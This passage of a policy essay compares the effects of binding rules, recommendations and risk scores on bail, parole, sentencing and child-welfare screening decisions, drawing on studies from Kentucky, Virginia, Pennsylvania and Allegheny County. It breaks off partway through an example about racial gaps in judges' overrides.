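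Kentucky's rule requires release for a small group of defendants, while Illinois's rule forbids money bail for every defendant but lets judges choose what replaces it. They may release the defendant, order supervision or, in some cases, order detention. Albright cites a 2025 study by Sims which found that daily jail populations fell by 16% to 18%, less than expected. That is still a bigger change than many voluntary reforms have achieved, but anyone designing a ban should ask what officials will do instead of using the forbidden option.

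### From the pandemic to 2026

Before 2020, Kentucky's officers had to release people automatically for most qualifying misdemeanours and could do so for many Class D felonies, the lowest level. Spalding (2021) reports in *New Data Helps Pave the Way for Bail Reform in Kentucky* that nobody was using the felony option. The same staff, using the same risk tool, released thousands of people under the compulsory misdemeanour rule.

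In April 2020, in response to the pandemic, the Supreme Court of Kentucky made the optional programme mandatory. Its *Kentucky Court of Justice Emergency Release Schedule for Pretrial Defendants* (2020) extended automatic release to non-violent, non-sexual Class D felonies, unless the defendant was at high risk of new criminal activity, and to various arrests for missed court dates and unpaid debts. From mid-April to the end of November, automatic releases rose to 31,336, from 15,281 in the same months of 2019, even though arrests had fallen. Releases by judges fell from 82,633 to 50,738. The automatic share of all releases rose from about 16% to 38%.

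The share rearrested rose from 8% to 11% among people released automatically and from 8% to 10% among those released by judges. Spalding, whose organisation wanted the orders made permanent, takes this as evidence that the wider programme was safe. The figures are mildly encouraging, but the emergency order moved felony defendants from one group to the other, so neither group had the same mix of defendants as the year before.

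The court began narrowing the schedule within days. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Supreme Court amends emergency release schedule* (2020) announced on 23 April that the schedule covered only new arrests and excluded probation violations and escape charges, among other categories. Later orders that year removed more categories. Chief Justice Minton (2021) reported in *Supreme Court releases order amending emergency release schedule* that defendants at high risk of missing court no longer qualified.

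The programme has been called the Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol since January 2024, and the court has continued to narrow it. *Pretrial Release Decisions and Outcomes* (Christopher, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2025) lists the changes. The 2024 order excluded people on supervised probation for a felony and some drink-driving cases. In January 2025 the court excluded Class D felony defendants at moderate risk both of missing court and of committing a new crime, and in June 2025 it excluded the remaining Class D drug felonies.

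The protocol was still running in 2026. The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page says it covers non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours and certain Class D felonies, and the May 2026 version of the Court's *Administrative Orders* list shows no amendment after June 2025. Sturtevant, Garrison and Collins (2025), in *Pretrial Release Outcomes 1/1/2024*, count 24,558 releases under the protocol in 2024, or 22% of the District Court cases they cover. Another 29% of defendants got out by posting money or property, and 18% stayed in jail until their case ended.

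The automatic rule has also shrunk, but differently from the 2011 presumption. Judges weakened that presumption gradually through decisions made in individual phone calls, and researchers took years to measure the decline. The Supreme Court narrowed automatic release through dated, published orders that list charges, so anyone who objects can see what changed and who changed it. But one order can remove thousands of people from the programme at once.

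### What a judge would have noticed

One objection to automatic release is that nobody considers the individual case. A judge might notice facts that the charge and the score leave out, such as the defendant's confusion when police arrested him or a threat he had made against a neighbour.

Albright's data give the objection some support. Before the programme, 10.5% of the eligible people whom judges released on recognizance missed a court date. She calculates that the rate was 19.7% among those who got the same terms only because of the programme. Judges had therefore picked out people who were more likely to appear in court, even among those with minor charges and low scores. Judges also saw the scores, and may have relied partly on differences between them that a rule with one cut-off ignores.

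To sort people this way, however, judges put financial conditions on 80% of the eligible group, even though four in five of the supposedly riskier people came to court without such conditions. Judges had also given these cases little attention in their short phone calls, and that attention was uneven. Among eligible defendants, the gap between Black and white people in the use of money bail shrank from 10 percentage points to 2 under the programme, whereas the 2011 recommendation, which judges could ignore, had widened the racial gap in non-financial release. Across all defendants the improvement was small, because most cases were ineligible, including a slightly larger share of those with Black defendants.

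Supporters of the programme can also reply that it shifts judges' attention to other cases rather than removing it. Four in five cases still reach a judge, and officers can refer an eligible case to a judge if it worries them. In *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026), the agency's head says that judges now receive the citation, the risk scores with a recommendation, and the defendant's record in Kentucky and elsewhere. That is more than a judge would have learned from the sample calls of 2019.

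This reply is weaker for people just outside the rule. Dunn, who has 8 points, gets a judge's decision only if staff can reach a judge by phone. If they can't within 24 hours, according to Darcy, they record the attempts, flag the file and try again at the next available time. Dunn stays in jail during that wait, while a man with 7 points and the same charge has already gone home. Kentucky could narrow that gap by letting the officer release people like Dunn if no judge has ruled by the deadline. This would not extend automatic release to anyone else during their first day in jail.

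## Comparing a change of rule with a change of score

Kentucky's judges have experienced both a new rule and a new score, so their decisions allow a comparison of the two. The state's automatic programme doesn't, because it takes the decision away from judges. In June 2011 the legislature attached a recommendation of release to a score judges already had, and non-financial release rose by 13 percentage points. In July 2013 the state replaced the score with the Public Safety Assessment and left the presumption of release in the statute. Stevenson found that release rose slightly after the switch, but the increase soon faded. When the state revised the new score in 2014, almost nothing changed.

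This fits the claim that rules matter more than scores, but the new score may have given judges little new information. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools whose accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Accuracy here is the chance that a tool ranks a random defendant who gets into trouble above a random one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. If both of Kentucky's tools fell in this range, judges had little reason to treat most defendants differently after the switch.

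The switch also slightly changed which defendants the rule covered. Kentucky's presumption of release depends on the risk level, so a defendant whom the new score moved from high to moderate risk gained the presumption.

Virginia made a similar change in 2013, when it revised the score it uses in sentencing and dropped socioeconomic facts about the offender. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found no evidence that incarceration, sentence length, racial disparities or reoffending changed. They mention this in a footnote without figures, so there could have been a small effect.

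### A better forecast for Pennsylvania's parole board

Giving officials a much more accurate score is a harder test of the claim. Pennsylvania's parole board received one after parolees killed two police officers in 2008 and the governor ordered a review. The new forecasts came from a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. For each prisoner, the board saw a prediction of no arrest, an arrest for a non-violent crime or an arrest for a violent crime, along with a rating of the prediction's reliability. The forecasts carried no presumption, and state law let board members weigh each case as they saw fit.

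Berk (2016), in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, compared parole decisions made with and without a forecast while forecasts were slowly being introduced. Between July and December 2012, whether a forecast was ready in time for a hearing depended mostly on the hearing date. Among 14,283 prisoners at their first hearing, the board paroled 62% of those without a forecast and 58% of those with one.

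About half of that gap probably comes from the mix of offenses in the two groups, not from the forecasts. Staff gave priority to prisoners convicted of violence, who made up 54% of the group with forecasts and 34% of the group without. The board paroled 52% of violent offenders and 62% of others. An extra 20 violent offenders in every 100 prisoners would therefore lower the parole rate by 2 percentage points (20% × 10), even if nobody read the forecasts.

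Berk concludes that the forecasts hardly changed how many people the board released but did change which people. His direct evidence for the second claim is weak. He fitted a model to the decisions the board made with forecasts, then used it to project what the board would have decided for 5,153 prisoners whose forecasts came too late. In that projection, the board would have refused 17% of the people it paroled and paroled 48% of those it refused.

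If 62% of these prisoners got parole, the projection implies that about 29 in every 100 decisions would be reversed (62 × 0.17 + 38 × 0.48). But Berk's models classified only about 70% of the board's decisions correctly, so about 30 mismatches in every 100 would appear even if the forecasts had no effect. The projection also implies a parole rate of about 70%, whereas the board paroled 58% of the people for whom it had forecasts. Berk warns against taking the figures literally.

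The difference in actual parole rates with and without the forecast varied by group. Among prisoners without a violent conviction for whom the algorithm predicted a violent arrest with high reliability, the board paroled 54% when it hadn't seen the forecast and 39% when it had. Among prisoners with a violent conviction and the same forecast, the rates were 40% and 41%. When the prediction for this second group was moderately reliable, the rates were 61% without the forecast and 43% with it. Some of these groups may be small, and Berk sees no overall change in the pattern.

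Arrests are better evidence that the mix of people released changed. After the forecasts became routine, the odds of a violent arrest while on parole fell by 34% and the odds of a non-violent arrest by 19%. Since the parole rate had hardly changed, the board may have been choosing safer people to release. But this analysis compares earlier releases with later ones, and board members were also learning how to think about risk. The published version, Berk (2017), also mentions another reform, the Justice Reinvestment Initiative, as a possible influence.

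The flat release rate is still informative, because Berk describes the forecasts as much more accurate than the scales the board had been using. But the board had used risk tools for decades and already had most of the same facts, and Berk studied its decisions while the forecasts were still new to its members. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no other working example of advanced machine learning in this field, so nobody knows how officials would respond to a much better score once they trusted it.

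### An old score with a new grid

Virginia's pretrial agencies did the opposite, keeping their score and adding a recommendation. Their officers already used an eight-question checklist that sorted defendants into five risk levels, but had no guidance on what to recommend to the judge at each level. A new grid, called Praxis, used the risk level and the type of charge to produce a recommendation on release and a level of supervision.

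In *Risk-Based Pretrial Release Recommendation and Supervision Guidelines* (2015), Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance randomly assigned 29 agencies to four groups. Two groups received Praxis, with training for officers and others in the local justice system, and two didn't. One group in each pair received training in supervision techniques. The trial ran for a year from July 2013.

Officers without the Praxis grid recommended release on a promise or an unsecured bond in 23.9% of cases, and officers with it did so in 37.6%. Judges granted such release at the first court appearance in 8.9% of cases without Praxis and 14.5% with it. Praxis was associated with a rise of 13.7 percentage points in how often officers recommended such release and 5.6 points in how often judges granted it.

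The trial's counts imply that judges granted release in only 29% of the cases where an officer recommended it, and in 4% of the cases where an officer didn't. Even if the recommendation caused that whole 25-point difference, an extra 13.7 recommendations per 100 cases would explain only about 3.5 of the 5.6 extra releases. The rest could come from the training outside the agencies, or from differences between the agencies that existed before the trial.

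Those earlier differences are a serious concern with so few agencies. A single large, lenient city in a Praxis group could produce much of the effect. The trial covered 32,760 cases, but cases from the same agency share officers and judges, so they aren't 32,760 independent tests of the grid. Danner and colleagues adjusted for risk level, charge, race, sex and age, but that wouldn't remove a difference in local habits.

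Stevenson criticises the study because the tool's designers ran it and reported it in little detail. VanNostrand had co-written the guidelines that introduced Praxis and earlier work on the checklist. The main outcome also counts only release without upfront payment at the first appearance, so a defendant who posted a secured bond that afternoon counts as not released. The 5.6-point increase may therefore overstate how many more people got out of jail, as the figures for non-financial release did in Kentucky.

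The evidence that Praxis changed the officers' own behaviour is firmer. Trained officers followed its release recommendation in 80% of cases. Of their 2,080 departures, 1,993 were harsher than the grid, much like the one-sided overrides of North Carolina's magistrates. Trained officers also chose the grid's supervision level for released defendants in 84% of cases, whereas untrained officers' choices happened to match it in 36%. Judges did not have to approve each of these choices, and monthly progress checks gave officers a reason to keep to the grid. Praxis therefore had a larger effect on the officers it applied to than on judges, who remained free to ignore the officers' advice.

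### Making a binding rule advisory

The best-known change of rule in American sentencing weakened the federal sentencing guidelines. The guidelines use the seriousness of the offence and a points total for the offender's criminal record to calculate a range of months in prison. Judges once had to sentence within that range unless they found a permitted reason to depart from it. In January 2005, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that this system violated the right to a jury trial because it could require a judge to impose a longer sentence based on facts that no jury had found. The Court remedied this by making the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range, consider it and explain a sentence outside it.

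*Booker* therefore kept the formula and weakened the rule. Judges then sentenced below the range more often, as the claim about rules predicts. But they kept using the range as their starting point, so a calculated number may influence judges even when they are free to reject it.

It's difficult to measure how much of the later change *Booker* caused. The ruling applied to every federal judge on the same day, which left no unaffected courts for comparison. Prosecutors could respond by choosing charges with mandatory minimum sentences, which *Booker* left in place. The Supreme Court gave judges more freedom in *Gall* and *Kimbrough* in December 2007, so a trend over several years combines the effects of three decisions.

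The guidelines also differ from a risk score because they mainly set a punishment for a past crime rather than predict a future one. A change in months of imprisonment can't be converted into a change in the share of defendants released before trial. *Booker* is evidence that weakening a rule can change decisions, but it doesn't help much in comparing the sizes of rule effects and score effects.

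### Virginia's sentencing score

Virginia's sentencing courts received a risk score and a recommendation together. In 1994, legislators abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, they set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. From July 2002, courts across the state used the score to identify which offenders to divert. It covered people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison.

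If an offender scored below the cut-off, the front page of the judge's worksheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The alternative was probation or a shorter jail term for someone facing prison, and a sentence outside jail for someone facing jail. The judge could find the score itself further back in the worksheet.

The tick also changed when a judge had to give written reasons. Virginia's guidelines are voluntary, but a judge must justify in writing any sentence outside them. Diverting an offender without a tick therefore required a written reason. When the tick marked an offender as low-risk, both diversion and the ordinary jail or prison sentence counted as within the guidelines, so the judge could follow or reject the recommendation to divert without explaining why.

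Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy*, citing Stevenson and Doleac's work, reports that judges overrode 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of recommendations against it. They overrode more often when doing so required no writing, as one would expect if effort matters. But judges who preferred custody would have produced the same pattern even if no paperwork had been required. Virginia's judges were still more lenient than their tool in over a quarter of the cases where it recommended against diversion, whereas immigration officers were almost never more lenient than theirs.

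Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect in two ways. They first compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it, and found that those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison and had sentences about 23% shorter. They then compared offenders eligible for the score with ineligible ones, before and after 2002. The overall incarceration rate for eligible offenders didn't change. In their 2018 brief, they put it at 81% before and 82% after, while the diversion rate went from 34% to 33%.

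Both results can be true if judges became more lenient with people who had a recommendation and harsher with people who didn't. A rough calculation shows how large these shifts might have been. If judges diverted 43% of those with a recommendation and 27% of those without, an overall rate of 33% means that about three in eight offenders had a recommendation. If the 6-point difference applied at every score and the total number incarcerated stayed the same, incarceration would have fallen by 3.75 percentage points for offenders with a recommendation and risen by 2.25 for the rest. In every 100 eligible offenders, between one and two would have avoided custody because of the tool, and the same number of others would have been incarcerated because of it.

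It is less surprising that the total number of diversions stayed flat given where officials set the cut-off. They chose it to pick out the 25% of offenders with the lowest risk, but judges were already diverting 34% of the eligible group. A judge who diverted everyone the tool recommended and no one else might have diverted different people without diverting more of them.

The sentencing of young offenders shows how far judges were from full compliance. Young offenders get high risk scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After 2002, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young offenders relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation shows that full compliance would have raised it by 15 points, so judges' discretion prevented almost three-quarters of the change. Discretion also limited any gain in safety from incarcerating the people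 most likely to reoffend, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the score less over time. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) likewise found no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable drop in incarceration.

A separate Virginia tool for sex offenders only partly supports the claim about rules. Since 2001, a score above certain cut-offs has raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300%. The rule allowed judges to be harsher with high scorers but gave them no new permission to be lenient with anyone else. Offenders just above a cut-off got sentences 34% longer than those just below it. But average sentences for rape fell after Virginia introduced the tool, because judges became more lenient with low scorers.

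Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient, even though the rule attached to it pointed towards harsher sentences. Sex offences made up only 3% of the sentences in the data, so this result is less certain than the one for nonviolent offenders.

### Trials in which a judge may ignore the score

The Dane County trial tested the effect of giving a judge a risk score without changing the rules for her decisions. The judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in half of her cases. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) developed methods for evaluating the trial. They noted that researchers had studied whether algorithmic recommendations were biased but had overlooked whether they helped people make better decisions.

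In this trial, the recommendations did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions about cash bail, meaning how well those decisions separated people who would get into trouble from those who wouldn't. Decisions based on the score alone were less accurate than the judge's, as were those of a large language model. On this evidence, a rule that forced the judge to follow the score might have changed more decisions and made them less accurate.

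The trial is a limited test of scores in general because it involved only one judge, and Raji and Liu's objection to half-and-half trials applies. The judge also received a recommendation with the score, so the trial can't separate their effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's wider review has the same problem because it groups scores with recommendations. It finds that algorithmic aids have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, which they partly attribute to high override rates. The effect could therefore be larger than this average where overriding is difficult.

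### The results side by side

The table lists changes of rule first, then changes of score or label, and last the Virginia sentencing reform, which introduced a score and a recommendation together. Effects are in percentage points, and a dash means there is no comparable baseline.

| Place | What changed | What stayed fixed | Effect | Baseline | Strength of design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
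| Kentucky bail, 2011 | Recommendation of release | Score | +15 non-financial release; +4.6 to +6.2 near the cut-off | 31%; 16% near the cut-off | Good, but only 82 days of earlier data |
| Kentucky automatic release | No judge for eligible cases | Score | −20.6 money bail | 33% | Strong |
| Virginia pretrial, Praxis | Grid that turns risk levels into recommendations | Score | +5.6 release without money up front | 8.9% | Randomised, but few agencies and thin reporting |
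| Immigration detention, 2017 | No more recommendations of release | Supervisors' final say | −5 release | 10% | Fair; flight-risk scoring changed the same day |
| Virginia bail, 2021 | Repeal of presumptions of detention | Judges' power to detain | +3.8 release | 65% | Fair; overlaps with the pandemic |
| Philadelphia bail, 2018 | Prosecutors' requests for money bail | Magistrates' discretion | +11 release on recognizance; 0 in jail population share | About 50% for release | Good |
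| Antibiotics, two US cities | Written justification | Doctors' freedom to prescribe | −7 inappropriate prescriptions | 23% | Strong; randomised |
| New York police stops, 2013 | Notes handed to a supervisor | Legal standard for a stop | +1 to +5 stops that found a weapon | 3.5% | Good near the date of the order |
| Kentucky bail, risk labels | "Moderate" in place of "low" | Recommendation of release | −9.9 non-financial release | – | Good near the cut-off |
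| Kentucky bail, 2013 | New score | Presumption of release | Small rise that faded | – | Weak; before and after |
| Kentucky bail, 2014 | Revised score | Presumption of release | Almost none | – | Weak; before and after |
| Pennsylvania parole, 2012 | More accurate forecasts | Board's discretion | −4 parole, about half of it from the mix of cases | 62% | Fair; nearly random timing |
| Virginia sentencing, 2013 | Revised score | Recommendation for low scorers | None detected | – | Hard to judge; no published figures |
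| Virginia sentencing, 2002 | Score and recommendation together | Sentencing guidelines | About 0 incarceration overall; −6 just below the cut-off | 81% overall | Good |

The evidence on release rates favours the claim. Changing the rule usually changed the rate by 4 points or more, while new and revised scores had no clear lasting effect. The contrast is most convincing within Kentucky, where the courts and the statute were the same. The evidence about the scores is the weakest part of the comparison, because other changes could easily hide a real effect of 1 or 2 points from the 2013 score, whereas a 13-point jump is visible in a simple chart.

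The risk labels are the main exception. In Kentucky, hearing "moderate" instead of "low" mattered more near the label cut-off than the recommendation did near its cut-off. Officials can move a label's boundary without changing the formula or the recommendation, so a label doesn't clearly belong to either the score or the rule. If labels count as part of the score, the claim fails near these cut-offs.

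The recommendations in Virginia and Kentucky also had similar effects near the cut-offs, roughly 5 or 6 points, and officials in both states could override them with little or no effort. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the studies measured different outcomes and the Virginia figure includes the effect of being labelled low-risk. But it suggests that Virginia's recommendation wasn't unusually weak, even though it had no effect on the overall rate.

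### How many people, and which people

Comparing release rates almost inevitably makes a change of rule look more effective than a change of score. A better score is usually meant to help officials release safer people and detain more dangerous ones. If a parole board uses it to free ten people it would have held, and to hold ten it would have freed, the outcome changes for twenty people but the release rate stays the same. Pennsylvania's forecasts may have had a similar effect, and Virginia's sentencing score almost certainly did on a small scale.

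Many of the rules, by contrast, came from people who wanted to change the release rate. Kentucky's legislators wanted to spend less on jails and prisons, so they set the cut-off far above the level that would have kept the number of releases steady. Immigration officials removed "release" from their software's options, which could only lower the rate.

These reforms aimed for different amounts of change, so one way to compare them is to divide the actual change by the change that full compliance would have produced. Full compliance with Kentucky's 2011 law would have changed at least 58 decisions in every 100. The law had a 15-point effect on the nine in ten defendants it covered, which comes to about 13 or 14 changed decisions per 100, or roughly a quarter of the possible change. Virginia's sentencing tool changed the treatment of young offenders by 4 of a possible 15 points, also about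 a quarter. Kentucky's automatic programme raised release on recognizance from 20% to 90% in the counties that joined last, which is seven-eighths of the possible change.

These fractions support the narrower claim that how hard a recommendation is to override affects how much of it officials carry out. They don't show that a rule has more effect than a score, because the Virginia fraction reflects both a score and a recommendation. They also leave out swaps between people with the same risk level, which would add to the number of changed decisions.

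A trial could settle more of this by varying both the score and the rule. Some courts would keep their old score and others would get a better one, and half the courts in each group would also get a presumption. Researchers would then use the same formula in every court to calculate the risk of everyone released and everyone held. If the better score made the released group safer only in courts with a presumption, the effect of each change would depend on the other, and it would make little sense to ask which mattered more.

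## Deciding whether overrides should be made harder

Officials usually follow a recommendation more often when departing from it takes more effort. The extra effort improves decisions if it mainly prevents bad overrides, and worsens them if it mainly prevents good ones. The override rate can't show which has happened, as two hypothetical courts illustrate.

Two hypothetical courts, A and B, each handle 1,000 low-risk defendants under a presumption of release. In each court, judges override the presumption 300 times and keep those defendants in jail. Some overrides are arbitrary, as when a judge always demands money from shoplifters. The people held this way are no riskier than other low-risk defendants, 10% of whom get into trouble if released. Other overrides are well founded because the judge knows something the checklist leaves out, such as a threat against a witness, and 40% of these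 defendants would get into trouble if released. Court A has 200 arbitrary overrides and 100 well-founded ones, while Court B has 100 arbitrary and 200 well-founded. Each court then starts requiring a written reason, and 200 of its overrides stop.

| | Court A: the arbitrary overrides stop | Court B: the well-founded overrides stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate, before and after | 30%, then 10% | 30%, then 10% |
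| Additional people released | 200 | 200 |
| Of those, people who get into trouble | 20 | 80 |
| People still in jail | 100 | 100 |
| Of those, people who would have got into trouble | 40 | 10 |
| Misconduct among everyone released, before and after | 10%, then 10% | 10%, then 17% |

Court B ended up jailing the wrong people. Even so, of the 200 people it newly released, 120 attended their hearings and weren't arrested, while the other 80 missed a hearing or were arrested. Somebody has to decide whether the freedom of the 120 was worth those missed hearings and arrests.

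Real courts could resemble either one. Making overrides take more effort discourages the ones an official cares least about, which helps only if her strong convictions are more accurate than her weak ones. New York's police officers dropped their least promising stops when they had to hand in their notes. But an officer who searches someone for a weapon learns within a minute whether he was right, while a judge who jails a defendant never finds out, so she has had little chance to learn which of her hunches to trust.

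### Measuring what detained people would have done

Before the new requirement, the two courts' records look identical, with 700 people released, 70 of whom got into trouble, and 300 people held, for whom the records show no outcome. An override in favour of release is easier to check than one in favour of detention, because the court can see whether the person comes back.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this problem using 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm depends on how detained people would have behaved if released, which the records don't include. That share is 98% if all of them would have stayed out of trouble and zero if none would have. Neither assumption is realistic, but the records alone can't rule out anything in between.

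The city's judges receive a report with two risk scores, a recommendation and some facts that the algorithm doesn't use. They usually decide before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes. The law requires them to consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest, so researchers can evaluate their decisions by the same outcomes the algorithm predicts.

Judges work rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random among people arrested at the same time. Different judges therefore see similar defendants, and Angelova and colleagues use the lenient judges to estimate what would have happened to people whom the strict judges held. The method has three steps, shown here with invented numbers:

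1. Take everyone whose score is below some cut-off. Suppose judges who release 80% of this group see 12% of those released get into trouble, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending the line to 100% gives 14%, which is the estimated risk of the whole group, including people whom some judges held.
2. Suppose this group makes up 80% of all defendants. An algorithm that released exactly these people would have a release rate of 80% and a misconduct rate of 14%. Repeating the first step with other cut-offs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at other release rates.
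3. Compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If a judge also releases 80% of defendants but 17% of them get into trouble, she has chosen worse than the algorithm would have.

Comparing judges with the algorithm at equal release rates separates strictness from skill. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but wants to jail more of them, will override it often and still match its misconduct rate in this comparison.

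Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The study appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same headline result.

They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 41% to 97%, and it depends heavily on how the line in the first step is drawn. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those got into trouble. The estimated rate for all defendants is 14.7%, which implies that only about 9% of the people in jail would have got into trouble. Drawing the line another way gives an overall rate of 13.5%, which implies less than 2%, a figure that is hard to believe for people judges had chosen to hold.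 If the overall rate were 16.7%, at the upper end of its margin of error, about 21% of those in jail would have got into trouble, and the judges would have done better on average than random release. The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for the judges beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

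Some of the fault may lie with money bail rather than the judges' predictions. The study counts a defendant as detained if he couldn't pay, and as released if he could. A judge who sets $1,000 for two equally risky people may therefore appear to have jailed one and freed the other, even though she treated them the same. The weaker judges used money bail more than the stronger ones, and did worse among the people who got out by paying it. In a court like this, restricting money bail might do more good than making every override harder.

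In the study, how often a judge overrode the algorithm did not predict how well she did, which is a reason not to target the judges who override most. A cap on each judge's overrides would restrict some of the best judges along with the worst. Experience, sex, race and political party didn't predict performance either. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, but that is a weak basis for giving them a different rule.

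The stronger and weaker judges differed more in what they paid attention to. The weaker judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the stronger judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances. A court with a closed list of reasons for overrides could leave out "lives out of state" and require a specific fact about the defendant instead. Nobody has tested whether that would improve weaker judges' decisions.

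### Child-welfare screeners who caught wrong scores

The best evidence for keeping overrides possible comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. State law requires an investigation after reports of serious abuse, but for most other reports, such as neglect, screeners decide whether to investigate ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 based on the family's records. In the tool's first version, a score of 18 or more for the risk of a child's removal from home produced a "mandatory screen-in" label, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

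The label "mandatory" was misleading. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes it as a default that did not require anyone to investigate, and reports that staff followed it in only 61% of cases between December 2016 and November 2018.

After the county introduced the tool, a database fault made the software read some facts about families as zero, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those screeners had seen. Screeners investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but 57% of those given it by mistake. They didn't know about the fault, and they needed a supervisor's approval to screen out any report with the label.

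Screeners did even better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case or provided services for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Reports that should have had the mandatory label were investigated about equally often whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

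This evidence is limited. Screeners still investigated more than half of the families whom the tool had flagged by mistake. Most errors were also small, and an error here means a difference from the corrected score, which could itself be wrong about a family. Angelova and colleagues point out in a 2022 draft that the study can't quantify how much the screeners' discretion improved accuracy overall.

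Screeners corrected scores that were too low, which needed no approval, more thoroughly than scores that were too high. This difference doesn't show that the need for approval stopped them from correcting more mistakes, because they hardly corrected overestimates even among reports without the mandatory label, where they were free to screen out. A likelier explanation is that screeners fear missing an abused child more than they fear an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that access to the underlying records and experience from before the tool arrived helped screeners catch mistakes. If so, an agency may get worse at catching them as it replaces experienced staff with people who have always worked with a score.

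The county has since added a default in the other direction. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the software preselects an investigation under a "high-risk protocol" when the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 is in the home. It preselects no investigation under a "low-risk protocol" when the score is 1 to 12 and no child under 7 is in the home. In both cases the screener sees the label instead of the number. Supervisors can override either default and "do so regularly". Hiding the number strengthens the default, because a screener can't tell a 12 from a 1. It also makes her less likely to notice a faulty score. In interviews the county cites, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

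Stanford researchers evaluated the revised tool for the county by comparing about 31,000 children from 2015 and 2016 with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), a summary of the results, reports that the chance of an investigation rose by 2 percentage points overall, with fewer investigations of low-risk children and substantially more of high-risk ones. The full report, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2023), attributes the overall rise to children under the high-risk protocol.

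The defaults probably changed whom the county investigated, but it's less clear that they made children safer. Repeat reports and removals from home fell, but the county had changed other policies too, and the later period included the pandemic. The share of investigations that led to an open case fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18% for the abuse reports that the county had to investigate regardless of the tool.

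### When the reviewer knows more than the score

A randomised trial in Colorado is stronger evidence for leaving reviewers free to override the score. For *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child-welfare teams access to a similar score for some reports and not for others, in a sample of 4,681. The teams didn't have to look at the score and could depart from it without explaining why. They investigated as many families as before, but hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose reports came with a score.

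The teams didn't achieve this by investigating more of the high scorers. Notes from their meetings suggest that the tool saved them searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on recent changes. Grimon and Mills estimate that forcing teams to investigate everyone above a cut-off would probably have done worse, but they couldn't test this because the law and practical constraints ruled out trying an algorithm that decided alone.

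Child-welfare teams and bail judges had different tasks, which may explain why discretion worked so much better in Colorado. The Colorado score predicted whether a child would end up in foster care, but the team had to decide whether a visit would help. A child can have a high score because of old problems the agency has already dealt with. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law required judges to consider exactly the outcome the score predicted, so they had less to add. The teams also had the caller's fresh account and about five people to discuss it, while the judges read a report alone and decided in minutes.

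An agency can use these differences before it has data on outcomes. If reviewers regularly learn relevant facts that the score leaves out, and have time to consider them, a heavy burden on overrides will waste some of that knowledge. A heavier burden will waste less if reviewers see little more than the score's inputs, or if the score already predicts what matters under the law.

### Unequal use of overrides

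Judges don't use overrides equally, even when any judge can override in two words. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, examined 383,080 bail decisions about men in Kentucky between July 2009 and June 2013. After the 2011 law, judges overrode the presumption of release more often for Black than for white defendants with the same risk level. The charges and the defendants' records didn't explain the change.

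Differences between judges explained most of the new gap among low-risk defendants, because judges in whiter counties had responded more to the law. Such differences can produce a large gap even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose a rural court has 50 Black and 950 white defendants and overrides the presumption in 40% of cases, while a city court has 400 Black and 600 white defendants and overrides it in 70%. Across both courts, judges override the presumption for 67% of Black defendants and 52% of white ones.

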